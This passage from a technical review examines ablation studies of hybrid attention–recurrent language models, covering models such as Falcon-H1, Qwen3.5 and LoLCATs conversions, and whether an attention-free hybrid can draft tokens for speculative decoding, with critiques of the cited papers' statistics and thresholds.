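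An error introduced early passes through every later layer, so removing attention from early layers should raise perplexity more even if all layers carry equally useful information. The difference between early and late layers is good evidence about which layers not to prune, but weaker evidence about where the most important computation happens.

### Falcon as the cleaner comparison

The Falcon experiment avoids several of the problems in the Qwen one. Borobia and colleagues removed the same number of branches for each pathway and left every feed-forward part running. Removing the SSM branches raised perplexity to 295, which is far below the vocabulary size of any current model, so the model still predicted much better than uniform guessing and the size of the rise is informative. Loss rose by 3.96 nats without the SSM branches and by 1.15 without attention, and this difference is the best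 evidence for the backbone interpretation.

Some of that difference reflects how the developers divided up the model, since Falcon-H1 gives the SSM branch about twice as many internal channels as attention. Dividing each rise by the branch's share of the channels gives 1.98 for the SSM and 1.15 for attention, so the SSM figure is still 1.7 times as large. The adjustment is crude because doubling a branch's channels need not double its contribution.

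Replacing outputs with zeros may also make the SSM branch look more important than it is. In *Hymba*, the SSM heads consistently produced larger outputs than the attention heads, so the developers rescaled both before combining them. If the same is true of Falcon, zeroing the SSM branch may disturb later layers more than zeroing attention does, whether or not the SSM output carries more information. Mean ablation would show how much of the 3.96 nats comes from using zeros.

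Borobia and colleagues don't report a random control for perplexity in Falcon either, only one for benchmark accuracy. A useful control would remove one branch from every layer, chosen at random independently for each layer. Repeating it while always keeping the first layer's SSM branch would show whether removing that branch causes much of the rise in perplexity.

Even a sound comparison of this kind would show only how the trained model depends on its parts. In *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, Koutsiaris (2026) instead trained versions of a small parallel hybrid from scratch, leaving out one branch or the other. Perplexity was 240 for the full hybrid, 239 without attention and 315 without the SSM branch. The SSM branch again mattered more, but training without attention did not raise perplexity. These results are at most weak evidence, because each version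 was trained only once, the versions differed in size, and a perplexity above 200 is very poor.

### Are Transformers more fragile than hybrids?

The first version of the paper also claims that hybrids have a "built-in resilience" that Transformers lack. Borobia and colleagues removed random layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a Transformer with 24 layers, and expressed the resulting perplexities as multiples of each model's baseline:

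| Random layers removed | Hybrid (Qwen3.5-0.8B) | Transformer (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | Transformer relative to hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 24 | 5,401 | 640,763 | 119 times |
| 18 of 24 | 229,517 | 4,700,430 | 20 times |

They suggest that when a hybrid loses a layer, the other kind of token mixer in neighbouring layers partly makes up for it.

The hybrid's multiple of 5,401 is its mean perplexity of 41,154 divided by the baseline of 7.6. In the four trials that kept the first layer, perplexity was about 46 times the baseline. The hybrid's apparent resilience therefore depends on how often the random draw removes its first layer. The Transformer's may depend on its own critical layers in the same way, but the paper gives no individual trials for it.

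If a 24-layer model has one layer it cannot work without, removing six layers at random will remove that layer 25% of the time. The chance of removing at least one such layer rises to 45% if there are two and 60% if there are three. A Transformer with a few more critical layers than the hybrid would produce more catastrophic trials and a far higher mean perplexity, even if its other layers were just as easy to remove as the hybrid's.

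The Transformer's perplexities are also too high to measure dependence. A baseline perplexity is at least 1, so the mean after removing six layers must be at least 640,763, well above Qwen2.5-0.5B's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. With 18 layers removed, both models have a mean perplexity above their vocabulary size, so the ratio of 20 compares two models that predict worse than uniform random guessing.

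A later experiment is hard to reconcile with the Transformer being extremely fragile. In their paper on speculative decoding, Borobia and colleagues skipped eight of the same Transformer's layers, a third of the total. Its most likely next token still matched the full model's 49.6% of the time, compared with only 20.3% for Qwen3.5-0.8B with its six attention layers skipped. The Transformer can evidently keep much of its ability without eight of its layers, depending on which eight are skipped.

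Whether a hybrid tolerates pruning better than a purely recurrent model also depends on what is removed. Muñoz and colleagues applied the same pruning method to Zamba2-2.7B, a hybrid, and to Mamba2-2.7B, which has no attention. Removing 14 whole Mamba blocks raised the hybrid's loss by 1.37 nats and the recurrent model's by 1.03. Removing 24 SSM modules raised the hybrid's loss by only 0.31 nats and the recurrent model's by 1.29. The hybrid had also trained on ten times as much text, so even a consistent difference would not have shown that attention was responsible.

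The revised paper makes the much weaker claim that the type of architecture affects how performance degrades when parts are missing. Its conclusions about the pathways are also narrower. It says that the recurrent pathways "dominate next-token likelihood under the tested interventions", and it places the largest effects in "early or mid-network components" instead of describing a steady decline from the first layer to the last. These statements fit the data better, but the claim about recurrent pathways still needs care for Qwen, because the tested intervention removed most of the feed-forward parts along with the linear attention.

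### Larger hybrids

Removing all attention has much the same effect on Falcon-H1-3B as on the 0.5B version. Borobia and colleagues found that the larger model's top-ranked next token stayed the same 67.1% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the smaller one.

For other large hybrids, the evidence comes from benchmarks rather than perplexity. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) zeroed the attention heads in the sequential hybrids RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has 51 billion parameters and attention in only four of its 32 layers. None of the three could then find a specific item in a long text. Jamba lost about 42 percentage points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of basic language-understanding tasks.

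Jamba thus kept some general language ability without attention, even though it is a sequential hybrid like Qwen. Unlike the Qwen experiment, this one changed only the attention outputs, not the feed-forward parts. The small drop on GLUE is weak evidence by itself, because most GLUE tasks offer only two or three answers, so a damaged model can still guess well.

A few heads can account for much of such a loss. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) disabled nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B by blocking what they read at the final token. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tests of stored knowledge stayed at about 70%. If ordinary text is more like the knowledge tests than like MMLU, disabling these heads would hardly raise perplexity.

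### Comparing parallel and sequential designs

Removing attention raised the loss by 1.15 nats in Falcon and 4.41 in Qwen. The models' designs may explain the difference. Falcon still has a token mixer in every layer, and its SSM branches learned to add their own contribution directly to the residual stream. Qwen's recurrent layers receive input that attention would normally have updated. This contrast is a matter of degree, because Falcon's SSM branches also receive input without attention's contribution from the second layer onwards.

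In the speculative decoding paper, Borobia and colleagues attribute the difference to this design, but their experiments can't isolate its effect. Qwen lost six feed-forward parts, while Falcon lost none. The models also differ in their recurrent mechanism, number of layers, tokeniser and training data, any of which could affect the result. Model size is an unlikely explanation because the results agree across the two sizes of Falcon-H1, but the effect of the parallel layout still can't be separated from that of everything else the Falcon-H1 models share.

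The simplest improvement would be to repeat the Qwen experiment with the hook on the attention modules. If the rise fell from 4.41 nats to near Falcon's 1.15, most of the reported difference would have come from the layer skip. A stricter test needs two models that differ only in layout. *Hymba* compares such a pair, with 300 million parameters each and the same training data, and reports that the parallel version scored higher on both recall and commonsense reasoning. It does not report the effect of removing attention from the sequential version.

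## Results in converted models and in models trained without attention

The hybrids in the previous section trained with both pathways from the start. Engineers can also convert a finished Transformer into a hybrid by replacing its attention with a mixture that takes less compute and training it briefly. Ablation can then show whether the converted model uses its new part at all. Models trained without attention help show how much of the damage from removing attention comes from removing it suddenly.

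### A converted model that ignores its new part

Conversion is attractive because it can take 0.02% or less of the data that went into the original model. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, examined LoLCATs, which they regard as the leading method. It produces a kind of parallel hybrid. In their version, each layer applies softmax attention to a sliding window of the last 64 tokens and linear attention to everything earlier, then averages the two:

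output = ½ × window attention + ½ × linear attention

The window is the model's attention pathway, and the linear part is its recurrent pathway. Benfeghoul and colleagues converted Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and also tested a Llama-3.1-8B that the LoLCATs developers had converted. They then set the output of one part or both to zero. Their measure was average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, not perplexity, and random guessing would score about 33:

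| Active parts | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| Softmax attention to the first eight tokens only | 35.21 | 34.85 | not tested |
| No attention of either kind | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

The converted Mistral kept 96% of the original's accuracy, but switching off the linear part made no difference, and the linear part alone did barely better than nothing. In effect, the conversion had produced a Transformer that could attend only to the last 64 tokens, though an ordinary evaluation would have counted it as a success. Benfeghoul and colleagues point to similar results for Liger, another conversion method.

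Ablation is most useful when removing a component leaves performance unchanged, because that result shows the model did not need the component for the task. A large drop is hard to interpret because the rest of the model has had no chance to adjust to the removal.

The conclusion depends on the task. The linear part handles only tokens outside the window, so it has no effect on questions shorter than 64 tokens. This probably explains why Mistral scored exactly 68.35 with and without it on WinoGrande, a test made of short sentences. HellaSwag and MMLU have longer questions, so they are more informative. Removing the linear part from Mistral changed its scores only slightly, from 71.28 to 70.57 on HellaSwag and from 45.44 to 46.56 on MMLU. Llama-3-8B did make some use of its linear part, since its HellaSwag score fell from 71.62 to 65.08 without it.

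Perplexity on long documents would be a stricter test than multiple-choice accuracy. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, about 97% of the predictions come after the text is longer than the window, and each could show a small contribution that multiple-choice accuracy misses.

### How training bypassed the linear part

LoLCATs trains in two stages. The first teaches the linear part to make the combined output match that of the original attention:

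error = ‖original attention output − (½ × window + ½ × linear)‖²

The second fine-tunes the model's attention weights with LoRA, with both the window and the linear part running. If the window can reproduce most of the original output, little error remains for the linear part to correct. Fine-tuning can then lower the loss further by relying on the window, the more expressive of the two.

Benfeghoul and colleagues tested the first stage by training the linear part of Mistral on different targets and scoring it alone, before any fine-tuning. It scored 47.23 when trained to match the original attention output without help from the window, and 46.94 when trained to match the original attention weights. With the combined target that LoLCATs uses, it scored only 35.41, about one point better than no attention at all. The linear part could therefore learn something useful, but the combined target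 did little to make it do so.

The target does not fully explain the results. The best of the three reached only 38.22 in Llama-3-8B and 35.45 in Llama-3.1-8B. Benfeghoul and colleagues suggest that these models may be particularly hard to convert, but do not say why.

### Dropping the window during training

One remedy is to switch the sliding window off at random during fine-tuning, so that only the linear part can lower the loss while it is off. Benfeghoul and colleagues call this Scheduled Sliding-window Dropout. In one version, they dropped the window 90% of the time during the first pass through the data, 75% during the second and 50% after that.

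After one pass, both intact models scored slightly higher than under LoLCATs, and both now lost several points without the linear part. Mistral fell from 66.15 to 62.39 and Llama-3-8B from 68.12 to 62.65. Most of Mistral's loss came from HellaSwag, where its score fell from 71.55 to 53.77, while its scores on WinoGrande and the easier science questions hardly changed. This pattern would be expected if the linear part now carries information from beyond the window.

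The window in this experiment covered only 32 tokens, so removing the linear part also reduced the amount of text the model could use. But the same pattern appeared with a 64-token window when the researchers trained the linear part alone and added the window afterwards, without training the two together. In that setup, Mistral scored 66.02 with both parts and 61.66 with only the window.

Even so, a drop in accuracy when the linear part's output is replaced with zeros doesn't prove that the linear part carries information. Once a text is longer than the window, the window no longer includes the first token, which is often an attention sink. The linear part may partly make up for the missing sink by supplying a constant that later layers depend on. Replacing its output with its mean instead of zeros would help distinguish the two possibilities.

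The balance between the linear part and the window may also be unstable. Removing the linear part made Mistral 3.8 points worse after one training pass but only 2.3 points worse after five, which suggests that the model was gradually going back to relying on the window. Benfeghoul and colleagues do not report how well the linear part works alone after this training.

### Models trained without attention

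The small hybrid that Koutsiaris trained predicted text about as well without its attention branch as with it. Another version of the hybrid, with ordinary feed-forward parts, had a perplexity of 231, slightly better than the 239 for the SSM branch alone.

That comparison is not quite fair, because both single-branch versions used a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only two of eight feed-forward networks. The perplexity of 315 for attention alone is a poor guide to attention in general, since an ordinary Transformer with fewer active parameters reached 263. The test text may also overlap with the training text.

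Larger and better-matched experiments also find small gaps. At Meta, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, trained models of similar size on the same 60 billion tokens. Their models without attention use Mamba-2 in every layer. The sequential hybrids have two attention layers, and the parallel one has two layers that run attention and Mamba-2 side by side:

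| Models | Loss without attention | Loss of the hybrid | Gap (nats) | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues, 350 million parameters, sequential | 2.880 | 2.860 | 0.020 | 1.020 |
| Bae and colleagues, 1 billion, sequential | 2.758 | 2.735 | 0.023 | 1.023 |
| Bae and colleagues, 1 billion, parallel | 2.758 | 2.728 | 0.030 | 1.030 |
| Koutsiaris, about 200 million active, parallel | 5.476 | 5.480 | −0.004 | 0.996 |

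A Transformer with a billion parameters had a loss of 2.750, only 0.008 nats lower than the model without attention. One attention layer out of 13 lowered the loss by 0.017 nats, about half of the 0.033-nat reduction from the best sequential mix, which had seven attention layers out of 14.

The size of the gap depends on the recurrent mechanism. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for models of about a billion parameters on mathematics, code and question answering. With Gated DeltaNet, the score was 0.677 bits per byte without attention and 0.669 with attention in a quarter of the layers. Assuming about four bytes per token, the gap is roughly 0.02 nats per token, similar to Meta's. With Mamba-2, the scores were 0.72 and 0.698, a gap nearly three times as large. At 370 million parameters, the pure Gated DeltaNet model did slightly better than every hybrid.

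Such comparisons can mislead, because a problem with a model's implementation or training can make its design look as if it needs attention. In an earlier version of the paper, Merrill and colleagues gave the billion-parameter Mamba-2 model a score of 2.39 without attention and 0.77 with it, which would make attention look indispensable. In the later version, the score without attention is 0.72.

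The amount of training also affects how well models without attention compare with Transformers. In 2024, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained models with 8 billion parameters. After 1.1 trillion tokens, their Mamba-2 model, which has no attention, scored 29.2% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, while the Transformer scored 46.3%. In a separate run on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7% and the Transformer 50.1%. On 12 tasks, the models from the longer run averaged 54.7% for Mamba-2, 53.2% for the Transformer and 55.8% for a hybrid with four attention layers.

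Attention can add little to average accuracy on general language tasks but much more to recall from long texts. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models covering six recurrent mechanisms and several proportions of attention. Average accuracy on general language tasks was 47.2% without attention and between 47.6% and 48.0% in hybrids of recurrent and attention layers. The average score on tests of recall from long texts was 0.256 without attention and 0.397 with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones.

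### Removing attention and never having it

Training without attention raised perplexity by 2% to 3% in Meta's experiments. Removing attention from the trained Falcon-H1-0.5B more than tripled it, and skipping the attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B multiplied it by 82. MMLU scores show a similar contrast. After the longer training run, the model that Waleffe and colleagues trained without attention scored 4.9 percentage points below their hybrid, while Jamba lost about 42 points when Michalak and Abreu zeroed its attention heads. The exact ratios mean little because these models differ in size, data and design, but those differences alone probably don't explain why log-perplexity was only about 0.03 nats higher in models trained without attention, yet rose by more than 1 nat when attention was removed after training.

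The rise in loss after removal has two parts:

rise after removal = (L_without − L_intact) + (L_removed − L_without)

Here L_intact is the loss of the intact hybrid, L_removed is its loss with attention switched off, and L_without is the loss of a comparable model trained without attention. The first bracket measures how much attention lowers the loss compared with a model trained without it. The second measures the additional loss from removing attention from a model that learned to rely on it. If Falcon's first bracket were 0.03 nats, as in Meta's parallel comparison, the second would account for 1.12 nats of Falcon's 1.15-nat rise in loss, or 97%.

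A small example shows how the second part can become so large. Suppose a model must give the correct one of two tokens a higher raw score. In the trained hybrid, attention adds 5 to the correct token's lead and the recurrent pathway adds 1. The recurrent pathway could have learned to add 5 by itself, but attention had already made the loss very small, so doing so would have reduced it very little.

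| Model | Lead of the correct token | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact hybrid | 6 | 0.002 |
| Hybrid with attention removed | 1 | 0.313 |
| Model trained without attention | 5 | 0.007 |

Removing attention after training raises the loss by 0.311 nats, while training without it raises the loss by only about 0.004 nats. Removal has a further problem in real models, where later layers have learned to use attention's output and may work poorly without it.

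Benfeghoul and colleagues' results for Mistral come close to showing both effects in one model. The original Mistral scored 74.60 on HellaSwag. With its original weights but only the 64-token window, it scored 51.19. After LoLCATs fine-tuning, it scored 70.57 with only the window. Neither restricted model had direct access to anything more than 64 tokens back, so fine-tuning recovered about 19 of the 23 lost points without restoring that access. The fine-tuning took at most five passes through roughly 25 million tokens.

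### What recovery training would add

Recovery training takes less compute than retraining a large hybrid from scratch without attention, which few people have the resources to do. The experimenter trains the remaining weights on ordinary text with attention removed. The loss at the start is the usual ablation result. The loss falls as the model adapts, and the remaining rise over the original model's loss is an estimate of how much attention provides that the other parts have not learned to replace. Longer training could reduce this rise further.

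As with pruned Transformers, the intact hybrid should receive the same extra training, and the test text should come from sources not used in that training, because learning the style of one collection can look like recovery.

A full recovery would show that the model can predict that kind of text without attention, but a failure to recover is harder to interpret. When Benfeghoul and colleagues replaced all of Mistral's softmax attention with linear attention, average accuracy rose from 34.40 with no attention to 46.94 after the first stage of training. One pass of fine-tuning raised it to 50.66 and a second to 50.75, so accuracy had nearly stopped improving about halfway to the original 68.26. Llama-3-8B reached only 36.05. Models trained from scratch without softmax attention can match Transformers on many of the same benchmarks, so the poor recovery may reflect too little training, an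 unsuitable linear mechanism, or weights that had adapted too closely to attention. A hybrid may recover more easily because it already has a trained recurrent pathway.

Recovery training can also change which attention layers look important. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes giving every attention layer in a Transformer a linear substitute, trained to imitate that layer while the original weights stay fixed, so that the designer can choose which layers keep their attention. A follow-up, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), defines the best choice as the one that performs best after recovery training. Removing a layer can do great damage even if the layer is easy to replace, so a ranking based on immediate damage may keep attention in the wrong places. The loss after recovery is the better guide for someone who plans to retrain the model, while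 the immediate rise in perplexity is more relevant to someone who wants to switch attention off temporarily without changing the weights.

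## Using the result to predict whether a model can draft without attention

Engineers can use the test to decide whether a hybrid model with its attention switched off could serve as its own drafter in speculative decoding, as Borobia and colleagues propose.

### How speculative decoding works

A language model needs a full pass for every token it writes, but only one pass to check a whole passage. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this difference to speed up generation without changing the distribution of the output. Each round has four steps:

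1. A cheap draft model writes k tokens, one after another.
2. The full model computes its own probabilities at all those positions in a single pass.
3. The program goes through the drafted tokens in order and stops at the first one it rejects.
4. The full model supplies one more token, either to replace the rejected one or to follow the last accepted one.

A round therefore produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens. If the draft model gives a token x the probability q(x) and the full model gives it p(x), the program keeps x with probability:

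min(1, p(x)/q(x))

When the program rejects a drafted token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), where p(x) is the full model's probability for token x and q(x) is the draft model's. Suppose the full model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The program keeps a drafted A three quarters of the time and a drafted B always, so it accepts 80% of drafts. It replaces the other 20% with B, so the output is 60% A and 40% B, which matches the full model's probabilities.

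The chance of acceptance depends only on how much the two distributions overlap:

acceptance = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV(p, q), where TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In greedy decoding, where both models always choose their most likely token, the program accepts a drafted token only if the two choices match.

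Let α be the average chance of accepting a token, and c the time for one draft pass divided by the time for one full pass. If acceptances are independent, the expected speedup is:

speedup = (1 − α^(k+1)) / ((1 − α)(kc + 1))

By the formula, some draft length gives a speedup above 1 only if α is greater than c. Leviathan and colleagues mostly used draft models about a hundred times smaller than the full model, so c was below 0.05 and even a mediocre draft model helped.

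### A hybrid as its own draft model

Drafting with the hybrid itself needs no second model and no training. Borobia and colleagues tested it with greedy decoding on 200 prompts from WikiText-2, and included a Transformer that drafted by skipping a third of its layers. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where the draft and the full model have the same most likely token:

| Model and draft | Perplexity ratio | Total variation | Top-1 agreement | Acceptance, k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
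|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, no attention | 3.15 | 0.302 | 65.8% | 0.680 | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| Falcon-H1-3B, no attention | not given | 0.307 | 67.1% | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a third of layers skipped | not given | 0.473 | 49.6% | 0.520 | 0.326 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no attention layers | 81.96 | 0.803 | 20.3% | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

The paper defines its acceptance rate as the share of drafts in which the full model accepts all k tokens, but the reported numbers look more like the average share of drafted tokens accepted. For Qwen3.5, 15 accepted tokens in 200 drafts at each length would give 0.038, 0.019 and 0.009 for drafts of two, four and eight tokens, which match the reported values. On this reading, Falcon-H1-0.5B had about 1.4 tokens accepted per round with two-token drafts and 1.5 with four- or eight-token drafts, so longer drafts added almost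 nothing.

The perplexity ratios come from the earlier ablation experiments on the same two models. Borobia and colleagues call the relation between ratio and acceptance a "perfect inverse relationship". They propose that for new hybrids, drafting without attention is likely to be viable if the ratio is below about 5 and is not viable if it is above about 20.

### A rule drawn from two models

Only two models have both a perplexity ratio and an acceptance rate, and any two points with different values give a perfect correlation. The thresholds fall between 3.15 and 81.96, where there are no data, so thresholds of 4 and 60 would fit just as well.

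The models also differ in layout, and only Qwen3.5 lost feed-forward parts, so either difference could affect acceptance regardless of the perplexity ratio. If the layout decides the outcome, as Borobia and colleagues believe, an engineer may learn nothing from the ratio beyond what the model's description already shows.

Falcon-H1-3B and the Transformer both have acceptance rates, so one perplexity run on each draft would have supplied the missing ratios and added two data points. The 3B model would have been a weak test because it closely resembles the smaller one, but the Transformer's agreement is lower, so its ratio might have fallen inside the gap.

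A single ratio also cannot account for the differences between tasks. With four-token drafts, Falcon's acceptance was 0.495 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, 0.300 on general instructions and 0.208 on MMLU. The Transformer's was lower on GSM8K (0.106) than on MMLU (0.268), so which model drafts better depends on the text. Falcon's acceptance was highest on GSM8K, even though it scores zero on that benchmark without attention. Most tokens in a worked solution are probably easy to predict, so a model can draft them correctly even when it cannot solve the problem.

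### Acceptable drafts that would still be slow

Even Falcon's drafts would slow generation down. Borobia and colleagues estimate that a draft pass takes 78.4% of the arithmetic of a full pass, so c is 0.784. With two-token drafts, each round yields about 2.36 tokens but takes as much arithmetic as 2.57 full passes, so the estimated speedup is 0.92. Their formula, the one above, gives 0.83 if α is 0.68, but 0.92 is right if 0.68 is the average share of tokens accepted.

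Even if the full model accepted every drafted token, the speedup could not exceed 1/0.784, or 1.28. Falcon's top-1 agreement of 65.8% is below the 78.4% needed to break even, so the formula predicts no gain at any draft length. "Viable" in the proposed rule therefore means only that the full model accepts a fair number of drafted tokens.

The measured speeds were much worse, at 0.34 for Falcon and 0.03 for Qwen3.5. Borobia and colleagues attribute this to an unoptimised research implementation. They expect c to fall in long texts, where drafting without attention avoids reading a large cache. At the same acceptance rate, c would have to fall below 0.68 for two-token drafts to break even.

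Switching off attention in Falcon may reduce drafting time by less than it reduces arithmetic, because all 36 layers still run one after another. In more than 350 experiments, Yan, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2024), in *Decoding Speculative Decoding*, found that the time a draft model takes per token grows in proportion to its depth, even when the total number of parameters stays the same.

For Qwen3.5, skipping a third of all layers gave about 12 times the acceptance of skipping the attention layers (0.233 against 0.019 with four-token drafts), even though it removed eight layers instead of six. Borobia and colleagues explain that generic skipping preserves the alternation of the two layer types. If they skipped every third layer, the draft also kept four of the model's six attention layers. Drafting this way would still have been slow, because each round would need four draft passes, each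 with roughly two thirds of the computation of a full pass, to produce about 0.9 accepted tokens.

The recurrent pathway of a sequential hybrid can still help with drafting if a trained drafter reads its states. *ReaDy* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a small drafter to read the recurrent states of Qwen3.8-27B, and generation became 3.16 times as fast on average across seven benchmarks. That drafter also uses features from the full model, with attention on, so its success does not contradict the poor result for Qwen3.5 without attention.

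### Why perplexity tracks acceptance only in part

Perplexity and acceptance both depend on how far the ablation moves the model's predictions. If a text follows the full model's own probabilities, the average rise in loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the draft from the full model:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the total variation distance that a given divergence allows:

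TV ≤ √(KL/2), so acceptance ≥ 1 − √(rise in loss / 2)

A small rise in perplexity therefore guarantees good drafts. With a perplexity ratio of 1.10, average acceptance must be at least 78%, just about enough for Falcon to break even. The guaranteed minimum falls to 24% at Falcon's ratio of 3.15 and to 10% at the proposed threshold of 5. These figures are for sampling and are approximate for human-written text.

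The guarantee for greedy decoding stops holding at a smaller divergence. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) calculates the smallest divergence at which the draft's top token can differ from the full model's. This threshold is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, because a draft that splits its probability evenly between two tokens is only 0.69 nats from a full model that is nearly certain of one of them. Falcon's average rise of 1.15 nats exceeds this limit.

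A large rise in loss does not imply poor drafts. A later paper, *TVP* (Sharma, 2026), considers a token with a small probability ε under the full model and a far smaller one, εe^(−M), under the draft. The token adds εM to the loss, which grows without limit as M increases, but it adds at most ε to the total variation distance.

Suppose that at every position the full model gives 0.8 to a common word and 0.2 to a name from earlier in the text, and that the text follows these probabilities. Draft A has lost the name almost completely. Draft B still knows both words but slightly prefers the wrong one:

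| | Common word | Name | Perplexity ratio | Acceptance, sampling | Acceptance, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | | |
| Draft A | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 6.1 | 80% | 100% |
| Draft B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.3 | 65% | 0% |

Draft B has much lower perplexity, and draft A's perplexity is outside the range that Borobia and colleagues consider likely to be viable. But draft A is better for speculative decoding under both kinds of decoding. A model without attention could plausibly resemble draft A, because its recurrent pathway may predict ordinary words well but fail on the few tokens that require exact recall.

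### More direct measures at the same cost

Total variation and top-1 agreement don't require generating drafts either. An experimenter can compute both by comparing the model's probabilities on the same text with attention on and off. Total variation ranks the four models in the same order as acceptance rate at two and four draft tokens. Top-1 agreement reverses the two Falcon models, whose acceptance rates are too close to tell apart reliably.

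*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the top token changed was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of cases between 0.89 and 1.29. The four drafts that Borobia and colleagues tested give ratios from 0.99 to 1.13, so the pattern seems to extend to models without attention.

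Felicio then tested predictions on 43 pairs of full and draft models. Total variation predicted the share of changed top tokens with an average error of about 4%. KL divergence is more closely related to the perplexity ratio than total variation is, but its predictions were off by 9% to 12% even after calibration on the same task, and by 17% to 44% after calibration on other text. The KL predictions were worse because a few tokens with very large divergences can dominate an average, as in draft A.

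Yan and colleagues found that a draft model's accuracy on language tasks had little to do with how many of its tokens the full model accepted. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) recommends judging draft models by acceptance rather than by language-modelling ability alone.

### Two readings of the same rise

Borobia and colleagues interpret the 82-fold rise in perplexity for Qwen3.5 in opposite ways in their two papers. The first version of the ablation paper calls it "moderate degradation" and says attention plays a complementary role. The speculative decoding paper interprets the same figure as "catastrophic dependence on attention".

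An 82-fold rise looks moderate next to the 35,200-fold rise from removing Qwen3.5's linear attention, but catastrophic next to Falcon's 3.15-fold rise. "Catastrophic" fits the evidence better. Without attention, the model changes its top prediction at four out of five positions, so attention provides more than a minor refinement. The 35,200-fold rise is also too extreme to be a useful comparison.

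### Predicting damage from hidden states

If some measurement of the intact model could predict the effect of an ablation, an experimenter could skip the ablation altogether. Borobia and colleagues looked for one in the residual stream, using 512 tokens from WikiText-2. For each layer they calculated how much it changed the vector passing through it:

norm change = ‖h after − h before‖ / ‖h before‖

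They then compared this with the fall in benchmark accuracy when they removed a component from that layer. The correlation was 0.35 for Qwen3.5 and −0.27 for Falcon in the first version of the ablation paper, and 0.547 and 0.265 in the revised version. In the first version, they interpreted Falcon's negative correlation as a sign that parallel hybrids integrate their components more tightly, but the change of sign undermines that interpretation.

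The highest of these correlations accounts for only 30% of the variation between layers, and Falcon's accounts for 7%. Much of Qwen3.5's correlation may come from its first layer, which had the largest effect on accuracy and by far the largest norm change (1.98, against an average of 0.5 to 0.6 elsewhere). The reported significance is also doubtful, because a correlation of 0.35 across 24 layers has a p-value of about 0.09. The published value of 0.006 would require about 60 independent layers.

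Another measure used the logit lens, which turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities. Borobia and colleagues measured how far removing a component shifted those probabilities. The shift had almost no correlation with lost accuracy in either model, so this measure, like the earlier ones, can't replace running the ablation. In Falcon, the shift was largest for the SSM branches of late layers, yet removing all of those branches barely lowered the MMLU score.

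### Using drafting speed to find redundant attention

In *RAD*, Hoshino, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) do the reverse, using drafting speed to identify redundant attention layers. They skipped different sets of attention layers in Llama-3.2-3B, a Transformer with 28 layers, and used each altered model to draft for the original. Generation is fast only if skipping a set saves time and barely changes the predictions, so they treated the layers in such a set as redundant. An automated search timed 2,000 sets on summaries of ten book extracts and selected eight layers to skip.

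Hoshino and colleagues replaced those eight layers with recurrent ones, trained only the new parts, and compared the result with a model whose eight replaced layers were chosen to make drafting slow. With one type of recurrent layer, the first model scored 63.3% on GSM8K and the second 55.5%. On MMLU the scores were 58.3% and 55.9%. Drafting speed evidently helps identify which layers a designer can replace. But because the second set of layers was a deliberately bad choice, the comparison doesn't show whether ranking by perplexity would have done as well with less work. Hoshino and colleagues also note that timings on a graphics processor fluctuate, which can hide small differences between sets.

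### What a proper test would need

The quickest way to get more data is to switch off attention in one layer of a model, then two, and so on up to all of them. This would give a range of perplexity ratios for the same design, including values between 5 and 20. Repeating the test in several parallel and sequential hybrids, always with the hook on the attention module, would show whether models with the same ratio have similar acceptance rates regardless of layout.

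The researchers should measure perplexity and acceptance on the same kinds of text and report the average number of tokens accepted per round. They should set the thresholds on some models and test them on others. They should also compare the perplexity ratio with total variation and top-1 agreement, since the ratio is worth using only if it predicts nearly as well as those two measures do.

Speed has to be measured separately, with optimised code. *SpecLA* (2026) explains that a program running a hybrid cannot remove rejected tokens from the recurrent state by cutting off the end, as it can with an attention cache. It has to keep the state from before the draft or rebuild it, which takes time or memory. Felicio's predictions of acceptance were accurate but did not reliably identify the fastest draft, because the running time of compressed models did not fall in proportion to their size.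 The draft chosen by total variation achieved between 85% and 100% of the best measured speedup.

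## Checking what average perplexity misses

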